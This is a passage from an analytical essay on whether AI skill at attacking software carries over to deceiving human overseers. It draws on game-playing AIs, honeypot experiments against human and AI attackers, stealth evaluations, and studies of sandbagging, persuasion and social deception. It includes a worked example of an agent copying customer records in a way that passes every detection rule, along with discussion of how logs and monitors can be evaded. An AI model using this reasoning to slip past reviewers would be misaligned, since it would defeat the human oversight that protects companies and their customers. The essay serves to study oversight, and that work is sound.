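where u is the player's expected result, D measures how far its choices depart from the imitation model, and λ sets how much departures cost. A large λ produces play close to human play, and a small one produces play that mostly pursues the best result. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ, and used a low value for itself. It expected people to play roughly like people, and looked for a good response.

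The researchers tested Diplodocus in 200 games, each with one program and six people. Two versions of it had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. All the players were anonymous, so Diplodocus had no record of any one person's habits and earned these scores with only a general model of how people play.

These results bear on deception because a deceiver has to behave as its overseer expects. An agent that had practised only against software or copies of itself might write a change that passed every test but still looked strange to a reviewer, much as DORA's moves didn't fit with its neighbours'. But the gap closed quickly once the programs had human data, and language models have had far more of it than Diplodocus did. The experiments suggest that the missing knowledge comes from people rather than from more practice at reasoning. They don't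 show how hard it is to mislead a suspicious expert, since players in the no-press game never have to explain their moves.

Cicero, which Meta (formerly Facebook) presented later in 2022, did have to negotiate with other players, in English, while planning its moves. It learned from human games and the messages players had sent one another. In an online league, it finished in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game.

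Language models have since made such knowledge easier to acquire. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general language model to choose orders one unit at a time. The model outperformed Cicero after training on 1.5% as much Diplomacy data. Xu and colleagues credit what the model had learned before training on Diplomacy, but they also trained it toward an equilibrium, so the result combines general knowledge with strategic calculation.

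*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any language model play the full game, including the negotiations. After each round of messages, the model privately rates every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. It also records which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. Comparing these notes with its promises and orders could help researchers tell a planned betrayal from a change of mind.

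## Does hiding from logs carry over to hiding from someone who interprets behaviour?

The rules of poker and Diplomacy fix what each player can see. An AI agent working on a company's computers is less certain what others will see, because it leaves records that people may read hours or months later. Most of these records are logs, which a system writes automatically to show what happened, when, and under which account. One entry might show that an account opened a particular file at 2:14 a.m.

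No company has enough people to read every log entry, so software checks the entries against detection rules. A rule might raise an alert when an account enters ten wrong passwords in a minute. An attacker can plan around such a rule because it stays the same until somebody rewrites it. An analyst, who investigates alerts and looks through logs for signs of trouble, can also use what she knows about the company and ask its staff questions.

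### A copy at night

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's databases. At 2:10 one morning, it copies 30 gigabytes of customer records to another of the company's servers. The copy passes every rule because the agent's account has permission to read the records, the server is on the approved list, the daily limit is 50 gigabytes, and the company schedules maintenance between one and four.

The next day an analyst asks what the copy was for. The nightly backup had finished an hour earlier, nobody had requested another, and the server belongs to the team that looks after the office printers. Nobody had a reason to make the copy, though the analyst has found no broken rule or false entry. She noticed it only because she knew what the printer team does.

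Knowing how the logs work would not help the agent answer her. The agent would need to give a reason that fitted facts she could check with colleagues, and many of those facts are not in any log.

The reviewer's time is limited, though. If the company's systems made 4,000 copies a night and 1% had no obvious purpose, she would need ten hours to spend 15 minutes on each of those 40. In practice, rules decide much of what she reads, and she may never question an agent that passes all of them. To that extent, skill at hiding from logs carries over to hiding from people, because it keeps the evidence from reaching them.

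This protection weakens with time. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* includes incident investigation in oversight, along with audits before deployment and monitoring during use. An investigator reads old log entries knowing what happened next. If the customer records turned up for sale in March, a copy that nobody questioned in January would be the obvious place to start.

Some analysts are now AI systems. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes one that reconstructs an intrusion from a cloud provider's logs after an intruder touches a decoy. Every item in the reconstruction must be based on something in the logs, which limits what the AI can invent. But the intruder's actions produce some of the text in those logs, and the AI might mistake that text for instructions. The paper specifies a safeguard against this, but its prototype does not yet include it. Skill at handling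 logs may therefore carry over more easily to misleading an AI analyst than a human one.

### Traps for human attackers

Decoys let defenders use a simple rule instead of having an analyst judge the purpose of each action. Defenders add a machine, file or password that nobody needs for real work, so anyone who uses it probably has no good reason to. A decoy system is called a honeypot. To avoid one, an attacker has to suspect that somebody put it there as a trap, and knowing which actions raise alerts on real machines does not give them a reason to suspect this.

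*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the participants in the Tularosa study, all professionals who test companies' security by attacking it. Each spent a day working alone on a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For 60 of them, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but could not be broken into. The researchers told about half of each group, with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

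Testers who had neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits. The average was 4.8 for those with only a warning, 2.3 for those with only decoys and 1.9 for those with both. The effect of decoys was statistically significant, but the effect of a warning alone was not. Some testers who had only a warning still blamed their failures on deception that did not exist.

Only one of the 60 testers who faced decoys correctly identified any of them. That tester also mistook several real machines for decoys and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." All 60 set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine.

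Retrying failed attacks may have made things worse for the testers. Unwarned testers on networks with decoys received about 3,000 failure messages while trying to exploit one well-known Windows flaw, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these testers kept repeating attacks that could not work and blamed their tools or themselves. That explanation is plausible, and each repeated attack on a decoy gives the defender more evidence.

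Among the testers who faced decoys, those who had been warned set off their first decoy alert sooner, after about 12 minutes compared with 21 for the unwarned, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. But later they were more restrained, and only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned testers.

The network had no human defenders and no live system for detecting intrusions, and the testers had nothing to lose by being noticed. They also had a day for work that often takes them a week or more. The study is good evidence that skilled attackers can miss traps set in advance, but much weaker evidence of how they would do against a person watching them.

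### What AI attackers notice, and what they do about it

AI attackers often recognise a trap and attack it anyway. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton, who showed 21 models 174 samples of system information, such as file listings and web traffic. The models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. They marked traps for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human professionals in an earlier study. They were also better than the people at finding real weaknesses, with 77.6% correct against 44%.

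Across the 21 models, how often a model recognised traps had almost no relation to how often it avoided them. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised them in only 10% and fell for 68%.

The format of the test may explain a lot of this. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools and no memory. Marking a trap had no consequences, so a model that marked everything promising lost nothing by including the bait. The result shows that the models did not account for the risk of detection, but leaves open whether they could have avoided the traps if detection had carried a penalty.

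Agents that carry out whole attacks have given mixed results. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent called Rouxii identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% when its instructions included specific clues. This suggests that the agent mostly lacked information, which a developer or another attacker can supply in a prompt. A general warning may instead make an agent less effective. According to hrbrmstr, when Tracebit, a company that makes decoys, repeated the Tularosa experiment with AI attackers, telling them that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. An attacker who suspects deception but cannot locate it may waste effort or avoid real targets.

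Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a defender moves an attacker to a fake target during an attack. Their system placed decoys in web applications and watched for signs of an attack. Once it identified an attacker, it sent all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. They tested it against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026 and that ran on a DeepSeek model in these tests.

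Without the defence, Opus broke into 26 of 40 applications and ARTEX into 20 of the same 40. With the simpler of two versions of the defence, Opus broke into five and ARTEX into none, though only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs were valid. On 20 new applications, the defence also reduced ARTEX's successes from 15 to zero.

In 26 of its 51 valid runs against the simpler defence, ARTEX's exploits kept working, but on the copy of the application. The program had found a real flaw and used it correctly, but its technical skill didn't help it recognise whether the application was still the real one. In 28 of the 51 runs, the system first identified ARTEX because it attacked a spot the defenders had predicted, so this is mainly evidence that ARTEX missed the switch, and less that it fell for bait.

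ARTEX's reports show more about what it believed. The defenders had planted fake secrets, and ARTEX reported one as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across both versions of the defence. In one run it recognised a leaked administrator password as a decoy because the login failed, but it reported a secret key from the same file as real. A person who found one fake in a file would probably ask who had written the file and distrust the rest. ARTEX seems to have checked the items separately, as one might check the conditions in a program. But Roh and colleagues did not reconstruct the order in which ARTEX encountered the items, so it may have decided that the key was real before it found that the password was fake.

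Opus never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. This may be because it is a better model, but the two attackers also had different tools and instructions, and Opus had been asked to note any decoys it saw. Each attacker tried each application only once per version of the defence, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Whether to believe what a defender writes

Some defences work only if the attacker trusts a document. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 runs in which seven models attacked a cloud system, with nine kinds of deception used separately or together. One was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. For four of the models, the report alone cut the runs that achieved any objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed its warnings and stopped, leaving targets they could have exploited.

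Those agents considered what the defenders had done, but not that the defenders might lie about it. Wiener thought scientists were unprepared for opponents like these.

The stronger models were harder to mislead. With all nine kinds of deception in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10, while the other four models failed in all 40 of their runs. Astra took nine times as long as it did without the added deception. Tracebit's finding that stronger models resist decoys better is more credible because the company sells decoys and has an interest in showing that they work. But the comparison uses only about ten runs per model and can't separate the effects of hacking skill and general ability.

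Some planted text stops an attack without misleading the attacker about the network. In another Tracebit study of five models, described by SecurityBrief UK, a short string hidden in a decoy secret triggered the models' safety training, and full administrator access fell from 57% of runs to 5%. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) exploited other weaknesses of language models, including limited memory, and protected all 11 of the practice machines they tested. These results are useful to defenders but are weak evidence of how well an AI understands people. A model can have such a weakness and still be good at predicting a reviewer, and developers may remove the weakness in the next version.

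*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing deception of a suspicious observer, because an AI does the deceiving. A language model imitated a web application by inventing its responses, while an AI attacker tried to break in. Attackers knew the application might be a honeypot and could say so and leave. They identified the fake applications in 24% of runs on average, although one attacker, Gemini CLI, also flagged real applications as honeypots about as often as fake ones.

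The researchers then told the fake applications to convince attackers that they could not be hacked. Detection rose from 24% to 45%, even though the applications handled ordinary requests as accurately as before. Attackers also sent more requests, an average of 102 instead of 79, which gave them more chances to spot a fake. But requests rose by only about 30% while detection nearly doubled, so trying to persuade attackers probably gave some of the fakes away. An AI that tried to reassure a human reviewer could give itself away too.

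### When an honest agent looks guilty

Decoys depend on the assumption that nobody with a legitimate task will touch them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a case where this assumption failed. An AI agent doing a legitimate job in a small test network already had the correct key in its instructions. It looked at a debugging page, found a decoy that appeared to be a leaked key, used that instead and lost its access. An analyst who asked what the agent was trying to do could have found its assignment and the correct key.

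Ghifiardi also found that a decoy's position matters. In two exploratory sessions, a small model ignored decoys placed beside the route to its target and used a real leak. When Ghifiardi replaced the leak with bait, another small model took it in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leak without adding bait protected the records just as well, so the benefit of the bait was that it revealed who was attacking.

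Even rare mistakes by honest agents would make a decoy alert much less informative about scheming. Suppose a company runs 1,000 honest agents and one schemer, and each honest agent has a 1% chance of taking a certain bait while the schemer has a 95% chance. The company should expect about ten honest agents to take it, so an agent that takes it has only about a 9% chance of being the schemer. Someone would still have to find out why each agent took the bait, and an agent's skill at explaining itself would matter again then.

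### The missing defenders

Most cyber ranges leave out the people who would ask such questions. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that its ranges are easier targets than real networks because they lack active defenders and defensive tools. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

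A small chance of detection at each step could greatly lower a model's success rate. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, it would get past them only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). A model that finishes 30% of its attempts on an empty network would then finish about 6%. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, it would finish about 22%. The range measures the 30% well, but not how noticeable each step would be.

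A newer version of Mythos has since completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system, also in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

Some experiments in 2026 included automated defenders. In Ghifiardi's network, the system cut off the attacker within about a third of a second of a login to a decoy. Roh and colleagues' more elaborate defence used a language model to read the attacker's recent requests and add new fakes to the copy during the attack. ARTEX reported fake secrets as genuine in 17 of 51 runs against this version and 10 of 51 against the simpler one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both defenders responded to the attacker's actions without requiring it to explain them.

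### Measuring stealth against an overseer

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) tests more directly whether a model could get around oversight. Five tests measure stealth, which here means a model's ability to reason about how overseers monitor it and to avoid their control. Eleven measure situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and its deployment in pursuit of a goal. People also attempted tests to provide a human baseline. No model of the time passed more than two of the stealth tests or three of the situational awareness tests.

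DeepMind designed the tests to support a claim that a model is unable to scheme. It argues that a model that fails them almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming in real use. This argument assumes the model is trying to pass, so sandbagging would undermine it. A pass is harder to interpret, because getting around oversight in a prepared task may be much easier than satisfying a person who can ask follow-up questions.

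The 2025 scores are also too old to support such a claim about the leading models of late 2026. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

To test the skill needed in the night-copy example, researchers would have to include the analyst. They could have an agent take an action that passes every rule, then let people who know the organisation question the agent about it. Some of the agents should be honest, so that the questioners could not score well by suspecting everyone. This test would be slow and expensive, for the same reasons that deception is hard to score in training.

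## Does adversarial skill transfer in people?

Economists have tested whether people who outwit opponents for a living, including poker professionals, footballers and chess grandmasters, do better than students at unfamiliar games. None of these experiments had a hacker try to mislead a supervisor, but they show how far skill against one kind of opponent helps against another.

### Near and far transfer

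Psychologists call it near transfer when practice at one task helps with a similar one, and far transfer when it helps with a very different one. Someone who knows one programming language learns a second faster, which is near transfer. If programming also made them better at telling whether a witness was lying, that would be far transfer.

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The practice helped much less with the new figures than with the familiar ones. Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share identical elements.

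Breaking into a system and deceiving a reviewer both take planning, but only deceiving a reviewer requires judging what the reviewer believes, so the theory predicts partial transfer. But there is no agreed list of elements, so the theory is better at explaining a result afterwards than at predicting its size.

Chess lessons are a good test of far transfer because many schools offer them in the hope of improving other subjects. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?*, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) pooled 24 studies. Pupils who learned chess outscored other pupils by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. The effect was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the novelty of the lessons may explain part of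 the gain. A large randomised trial in 100 English primary schools found practically no difference in mathematics a year after the lessons. In later reviews that also covered music lessons and memory training, Sala and Gobet found that the measured far transfer was closer to zero in better studies.

Skill may fail to transfer even when two tasks have the same logic. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) studied 165 basketball experts at the sports network ESPN. Before a best-of-seven playoff series, the experts estimated the home team's chance of winning each game and its chance of winning the series. If the games are independent, the chances for each game imply a chance for the series. The median gap between the stated and implied series chances was 5 percentage points for the experts and 10 for readers of an ESPN blog.

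Months later, the researchers showed the experts rows of seven jars containing red and black marbles. In four of the rows, the share of black marbles in each jar matched a prediction the expert had made for a basketball game. The experts had to estimate the chance that at least four of seven marbles, one from each jar, would be black. The calculation was the same as for basketball, but the experts' average inconsistency doubled. Experts who had been consistent about basketball were only slightly more likely to be consistent about marbles. When all seven jars held 95 black marbles out of 100, most experts put the chance at 95%. The correct answer is over 99.98%, because four or more red marbles would turn up only about once in 5,000 tries.

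Green and colleagues conclude that the experts had learned rules of thumb about basketball rather than the logic behind them. Part of the drop may have another cause, since the experts chose the probabilities in the basketball task but were given them in the marble task. If security experts learn the same way, someone who quickly spots an unchecked assumption in a login page could miss the same mistake in a company's approval process.

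### Guessing what others will guess

The beauty-contest game tests how well people predict one another. Its name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. In the version Rosemarie Nagel used in 1993, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

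A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and names 33. A player who expects everyone else to name 33 names 22. The lecture slides *Guess ⅔ of the Average* call these players level 1 and level 2, and Nagel's results suggest that most people are around these two levels. Repeating the reasoning forever leads to 0, which is the only equilibrium because if everyone named the same higher number, each player would do better by going lower. But 0 wins only if nearly everyone else also goes that low, so a player who understands the mathematics still has to judge how far other people will think.

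The economists Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank ran the game online with more than 6,000 chess players. ChessBase's preliminary report, *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, gives an average guess of 32.2, which made the winning number about 21.5. That fell within the range for other groups, from 24.5 in Nagel's first experiment to 12.6 in a newspaper contest, where readers had more time to think.

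The 28 grandmasters guessed 33.0 on average, slightly higher than everyone else. If they saw that the theoretical answer was 0 and rightly expected others to miss it, their guesses should have been close to the winning number. Stronger players came closer, but only by one number for every 333 rating points. At that rate, a grandmaster's guess would be about 1.5 numbers closer than that of a good club player, who is rated roughly 500 points lower. One of the winners had asked several groups of people the same question, including mathematics classes, before answering.

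In a second round, participants played only against others of similar strength, so expecting weak opponents could no longer explain the grandmasters' high guesses. *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares* (Bühren and Frank, 2012) reports that grandmasters still acted much like other people, and concludes that their skills are specific to chess. But the group of 28 was small, and the participants had little at stake.

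Studies of grandmasters have given contradictory results in another game, the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can either end the game and take the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. If both reason backwards from the last turn, each expects the other to stop on the next turn, so the first player should stop at once. Green and colleagues describe one study in which all 26 grandmasters stopped at once when playing one another, and another in which none of the 16 followed the backward reasoning. Passing may not have been an error, because two players who trust each other both earn more by passing.

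### Footballers and card players

When a footballer takes a penalty, the goalkeeper usually has to dive before seeing where the ball is going. Each player therefore wants to be unpredictable, and the maximin strategy is to mix left and right in certain proportions. Several studies of real matches found that professionals seem to do this.

*Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) tested whether the skill carries over to a laboratory. Twenty pairs of Spanish professional footballers played a card game with the same structure as a penalty kick. Another 20 pairs played a game invented by the political scientist Barry O'Neill, in which each player secretly picks a joker or one of three ordinary cards. One player wins if both show jokers or if they show two different ordinary cards, and the other wins otherwise. Both should play the joker 40% of the time and each ordinary card 20%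 of the time. The professionals' overall proportions in this game were within 0.4 percentage points of these figures. In the penalty game, they also chose without any detectable pattern from one round to the next. Students who played the same games did much worse.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tried to repeat this with 46 students, 130 poker players at the World Series of Poker, 32 footballers from three American clubs, and a group of bridge professionals. The footballers played only the four-card game. In one of its two roles, 63% of them played at least one card more than ten percentage points too often or too rarely, and in the other role 25% did, compared with 5% of the Spanish professionals. In a two-card game, where the right proportion of red cards was 67%, students played red 61% of the time and poker players 56%, although the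 poker players reported winning about $120,000 a year on average.

Another part of the experiment bears more closely on deception, because it tested whether players could exploit a predictable opponent. Thirteen professional poker players faced a computer that chose each of its cards equally often, which is a mistake in both games. In the two-card game, a player who fully exploited the mistake would have won 75% of the time, and one who ignored it and played the equilibrium strategy would have won 50%. The poker players won 50.9%. They did better in the four-card game, winning 57.5% when the best possible result was 62.5%.

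Levitt and colleagues asked 12 of the footballers whether the four-card game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalties. They asked the other 20 to compare it with penalties. Five saw a clear resemblance, nine saw some, two thought of it only when asked, and four saw none. This fits the marble experiment, in which experts did not use what they knew because the problem looked different. But 44% of the players asked about their penalties said they always did the same thing, such as kicking left, so some may not have had any mixing skill to transfer.

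The American study also differed from the Spanish one in several ways. Its footballers played against teammates in locker rooms, without screens to hide the backs of their cards, and few of them were goalkeepers. They played 75 rounds in each role, while the Spanish players played 200 rounds in a single role. Levitt and colleagues do not know whether these differences mattered, and they present their results as a limit on the Spanish finding rather than a refutation.

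The economist John Wooders later found problems in the Spanish data itself, which Okano (2014) summarises in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*. Many of the professionals kept closer to the right proportions than random play usually would. Someone choosing at random would play about 80 jokers in 200 rounds, but would miss that number by seven or more about a third of the time. Professionals who overplayed a card in the first half of the experiment also tended to underplay it in the second, as if correcting the balance, and an opponent who kept count could have exploited that.

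Okano's own experiment suggests that people can choose in the right proportions without a career in sport. Thirty-six pairs of students discussed each choice before playing O'Neill's game against another pair. Three of the 36 pairs departed significantly from the right proportions, compared with eight of 36 students who played alone. Chance alone would produce about two in each group. A few minutes of discussion seems to have helped roughly as much as years of professional football were supposed to, though Okano could not establish why.

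Skill at outguessing people may not be a single skill. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014) estimated how many steps ahead people reasoned in two families of games and found no correlation between a person's levels in the two. If depth of reasoning does not carry over between laboratory games, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from finding exploits to misleading a reviewer.

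### Computer offenders and security students

In *Is There a Relationship Between Cyber-Dependent Crime, Autistic-Like Traits and Autism?*, Payne, Russell and colleagues (2019) surveyed 290 internet users about crimes that require a computer, such as hacking and recording what someone types. Many of the participants were recruited through computer science courses. No participant had a conviction or caution for such a crime, but 122 admitted committing at least one.

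The survey included a short test of social understanding, in which people judged how others would see various kinds of behaviour. Lower scores are better, and offenders averaged 8.8 while the rest averaged 8.1, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. Offenders had more advanced digital skills, by about 0.9 standard deviations. If technical skill brought much social understanding with it, offenders should have done better on the social test. The data are consistent with anything from an offender advantage of about 0.1 standard deviations to a disadvantage of about 0.4. However, the test did not measure deception or lie detection, and people may not answer honestly about their own crimes or skills.

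Payne and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether police were right to suspect a link between computer crime and autism. Offenders scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about autistic-like traits (23.9 against 21.4 out of 50, or about 0.28 standard deviations), and digital skills accounted statistically for about 40% of the link between these traits and offending. But only 4% of offenders reported an autism diagnosis, compared with 11% of other participants. Payne and colleagues are cautious about this difference because only 23 participants had a diagnosis.

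These results do not mean that hackers understand people poorly, because the questionnaire covers traits such as liking solitude and speaking directly, not how well someone understands others. Payne and colleagues also note that autistic people often do as well as anyone when they reason deliberately about social situations. Some researchers have reported difficulties with faster, less conscious social judgement, but others dispute whether that is a separate ability.

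Security teachers have noticed a gap between technical skill and skill at predicting opponents. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* divides adversarial thinking into technological capability, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning, and argues that courses have neglected strategic reasoning. *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports that students became significantly better at anticipating what others would do after two hours of basic game theory, so their technical courses had evidently left room to improve this skill. A better test score does not show that the students could predict a real intruder, though, and game theory alone predicts people poorly, as the beauty contest shows.

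### From people to models

Comparisons between occupations are hard to interpret because people choose their occupations. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, which pools many earlier studies, reports a correlation of 0.35 between chess skill and numerical ability, but strong players may not have learned their numerical ability from chess. A New York Federal Reserve study, described in the Taipei Times (2023), found that professional traders' success depended on how deeply they analysed other people's behaviour, while students' success depended on general intelligence. Trading may teach people to read others, or traders who cannot do it may leave the profession.

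People have limited time to practice, which can hide transfer between skills. Someone who spends ten years writing exploits has less time for negotiating, selling or managing people. She could end up less persuasive than a salesman even if writing exploits had made her slightly more persuasive. A language model does not face this tradeoff in the same way, because it learns from text about both code and people. A weak link between hacking and social skill in people is therefore poor evidence about whether the two will be linked in a model.

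People's failure to recognise a familiar problem in a new form depends less on their careers, so AI systems are more likely to share it. DORA, a Diplomacy program trained against itself, played very well with its own copies but badly with players who had other habits. Language models may have less trouble because their training text covers penalty kicks, card games and the theory that connects them. A prompt can also state the connection, much as specific clues helped the attacking agent Rouxii to recognise honeypots.

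Researchers cannot randomly assign people to ten years of hacking, but a developer can take two copies of an AI model, train only one to find exploits, and compare how well each misleads the same reviewers. Because the copies started out identical, talent or choice of career could not explain any difference.

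## Do the two abilities rise together in AI models?

No developer seems to have published such an experiment with exploits and human reviewers. But companies and government institutes test each new model, so there is a long record of scores. If breaking software and deceiving people are one skill, the models that are best at the first should also be best at the second, and both scores should rise from one generation to the next. They mostly do, but newer models are better at almost everything, which weakens this evidence for a single skill.

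### Scores on attacking software

AISI measures hacking skill partly by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses small, self-contained hacking problems to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase per year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

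These problems are now almost too easy to measure the strongest models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can complete. No model could solve any of the expert-level problems before April 2025, but AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

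By late 2026, the best models could also break into a simulated network with strong defences. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

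The models did all of this against machines protected by automated software, with no person or AI responding to the attack. A router error also let them reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

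### Scores on understanding and persuading people

Many tests of theory of mind in language models use false-belief stories like the ones Wimmer and Perner told children. Keller and Eisenmann review the results for GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 matched people on established false-belief tests and beat them at understanding irony, but its training data probably included those tests. When another team wrote new tests, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. On 40 newly written false-belief tasks, it did about as well as six-year-old children.

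Small changes to a story could also make these early models fail. In one classic task, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the model has to predict what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could do this. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still expected her to believe the label, although she could see the popcorn. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared once the story stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The models had made those errors because they missed this fact, not because they misunderstood beliefs. Better general reasoning can therefore raise a theory-of-mind score without improving a model's understanding of minds.

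A model may also have seen the answers to tests of hacking skill, but testers can easily find new problems because software makers keep disclosing flaws. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it still wrote working exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. New tests of social understanding take more effort, since someone has to write each story and check that people agree on the answer.

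The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff tested deception more directly in a study published in 2024. In one scenario, a burglar asks an agent where a valuable object is, and the agent can name the wrong room. GPT-4 chose the deceptive option about 99% of the time in simple cases. In harder cases, where the other person expected to be deceived, it chose correctly about 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. A suspicious overseer is more like the person in the harder cases. But she can also ask questions, while the agent in these puzzles only had to choose an option.

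Games with hidden roles require more conversation. In Among Us, a few impostors on a spaceship secretly kill the other players, who discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to throw out. In 2025 Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version. Models trained with reinforcement learning were generally much better at deceiving than at detecting deception, so even social skills do not all improve at the same rate. This matters for oversight because many overseers are AI models too. Werewolf, a similar party game, is the basis for WOLF, one of the three benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' survey that touch on misleading people with true statements.

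Persuasion is easier to measure in large studies. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), researchers asked people their views on political issues before and after talking with a model. Larger models changed people's views more. To separate size from other differences, AISI gave a group of open models the same further training, and the larger ones were still more persuasive.

AISI also trained two open models to persuade. In the more effective method, a second model predicted which of several replies would be most persuasive, and the first model sent that one. This shifted people's views by another two to three percentage points. AISI found that specialised training and prompting added more persuasiveness than size did, and that a small model trained this way could rival a much larger one. Such a model would probably still be poor at hacking, since small models generally are, although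 AISI did not report hacking scores for these models. If so, a developer who works on only one of the two skills can produce a model that is good at that skill and poor at the other.

The most effective prompt in these studies told models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, and it also made their claims less accurate. A person chatting about politics cannot check dozens of claims as they arrive, but a reviewer with the agent's code and logs can check a few, and one false claim might lead her to check the others. An agent that learned to persuade voters could therefore have learned habits that would help a reviewer catch it.

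Growth in hacking skill is hard to compare with growth in persuasiveness because researchers measure them on different scales. They measure hacking skill by the length of task a model can complete, which can double many times, and persuasiveness by how far people's opinions move on a 100-point scale, which can't exceed 100 points. A sixfold annual increase in task length and a gain of a few points in persuasion might therefore reflect equal or very unequal progress. Researchers can still test whether the same models tend to score highest on both.

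### Why a correlation across models proves little

Larger models with better training improve at nearly everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 98% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. It also scored 72.6% on a test of ordinary computer work, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%. These results don't show that practice with exploits made the model better at ordinary computer work. According to The Decoder, AISI shares Anthropic's view that the leading models' hacking skill is a by-product of such broad gains.

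A simple model shows how a shared cause can produce a strong correlation. Suppose that hacking scores have a correlation of 0.9 with a model's general ability, that social scores have a correlation of 0.8 with it, and that nothing else links the two. Across many models, hacking and social scores will then have a correlation of

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

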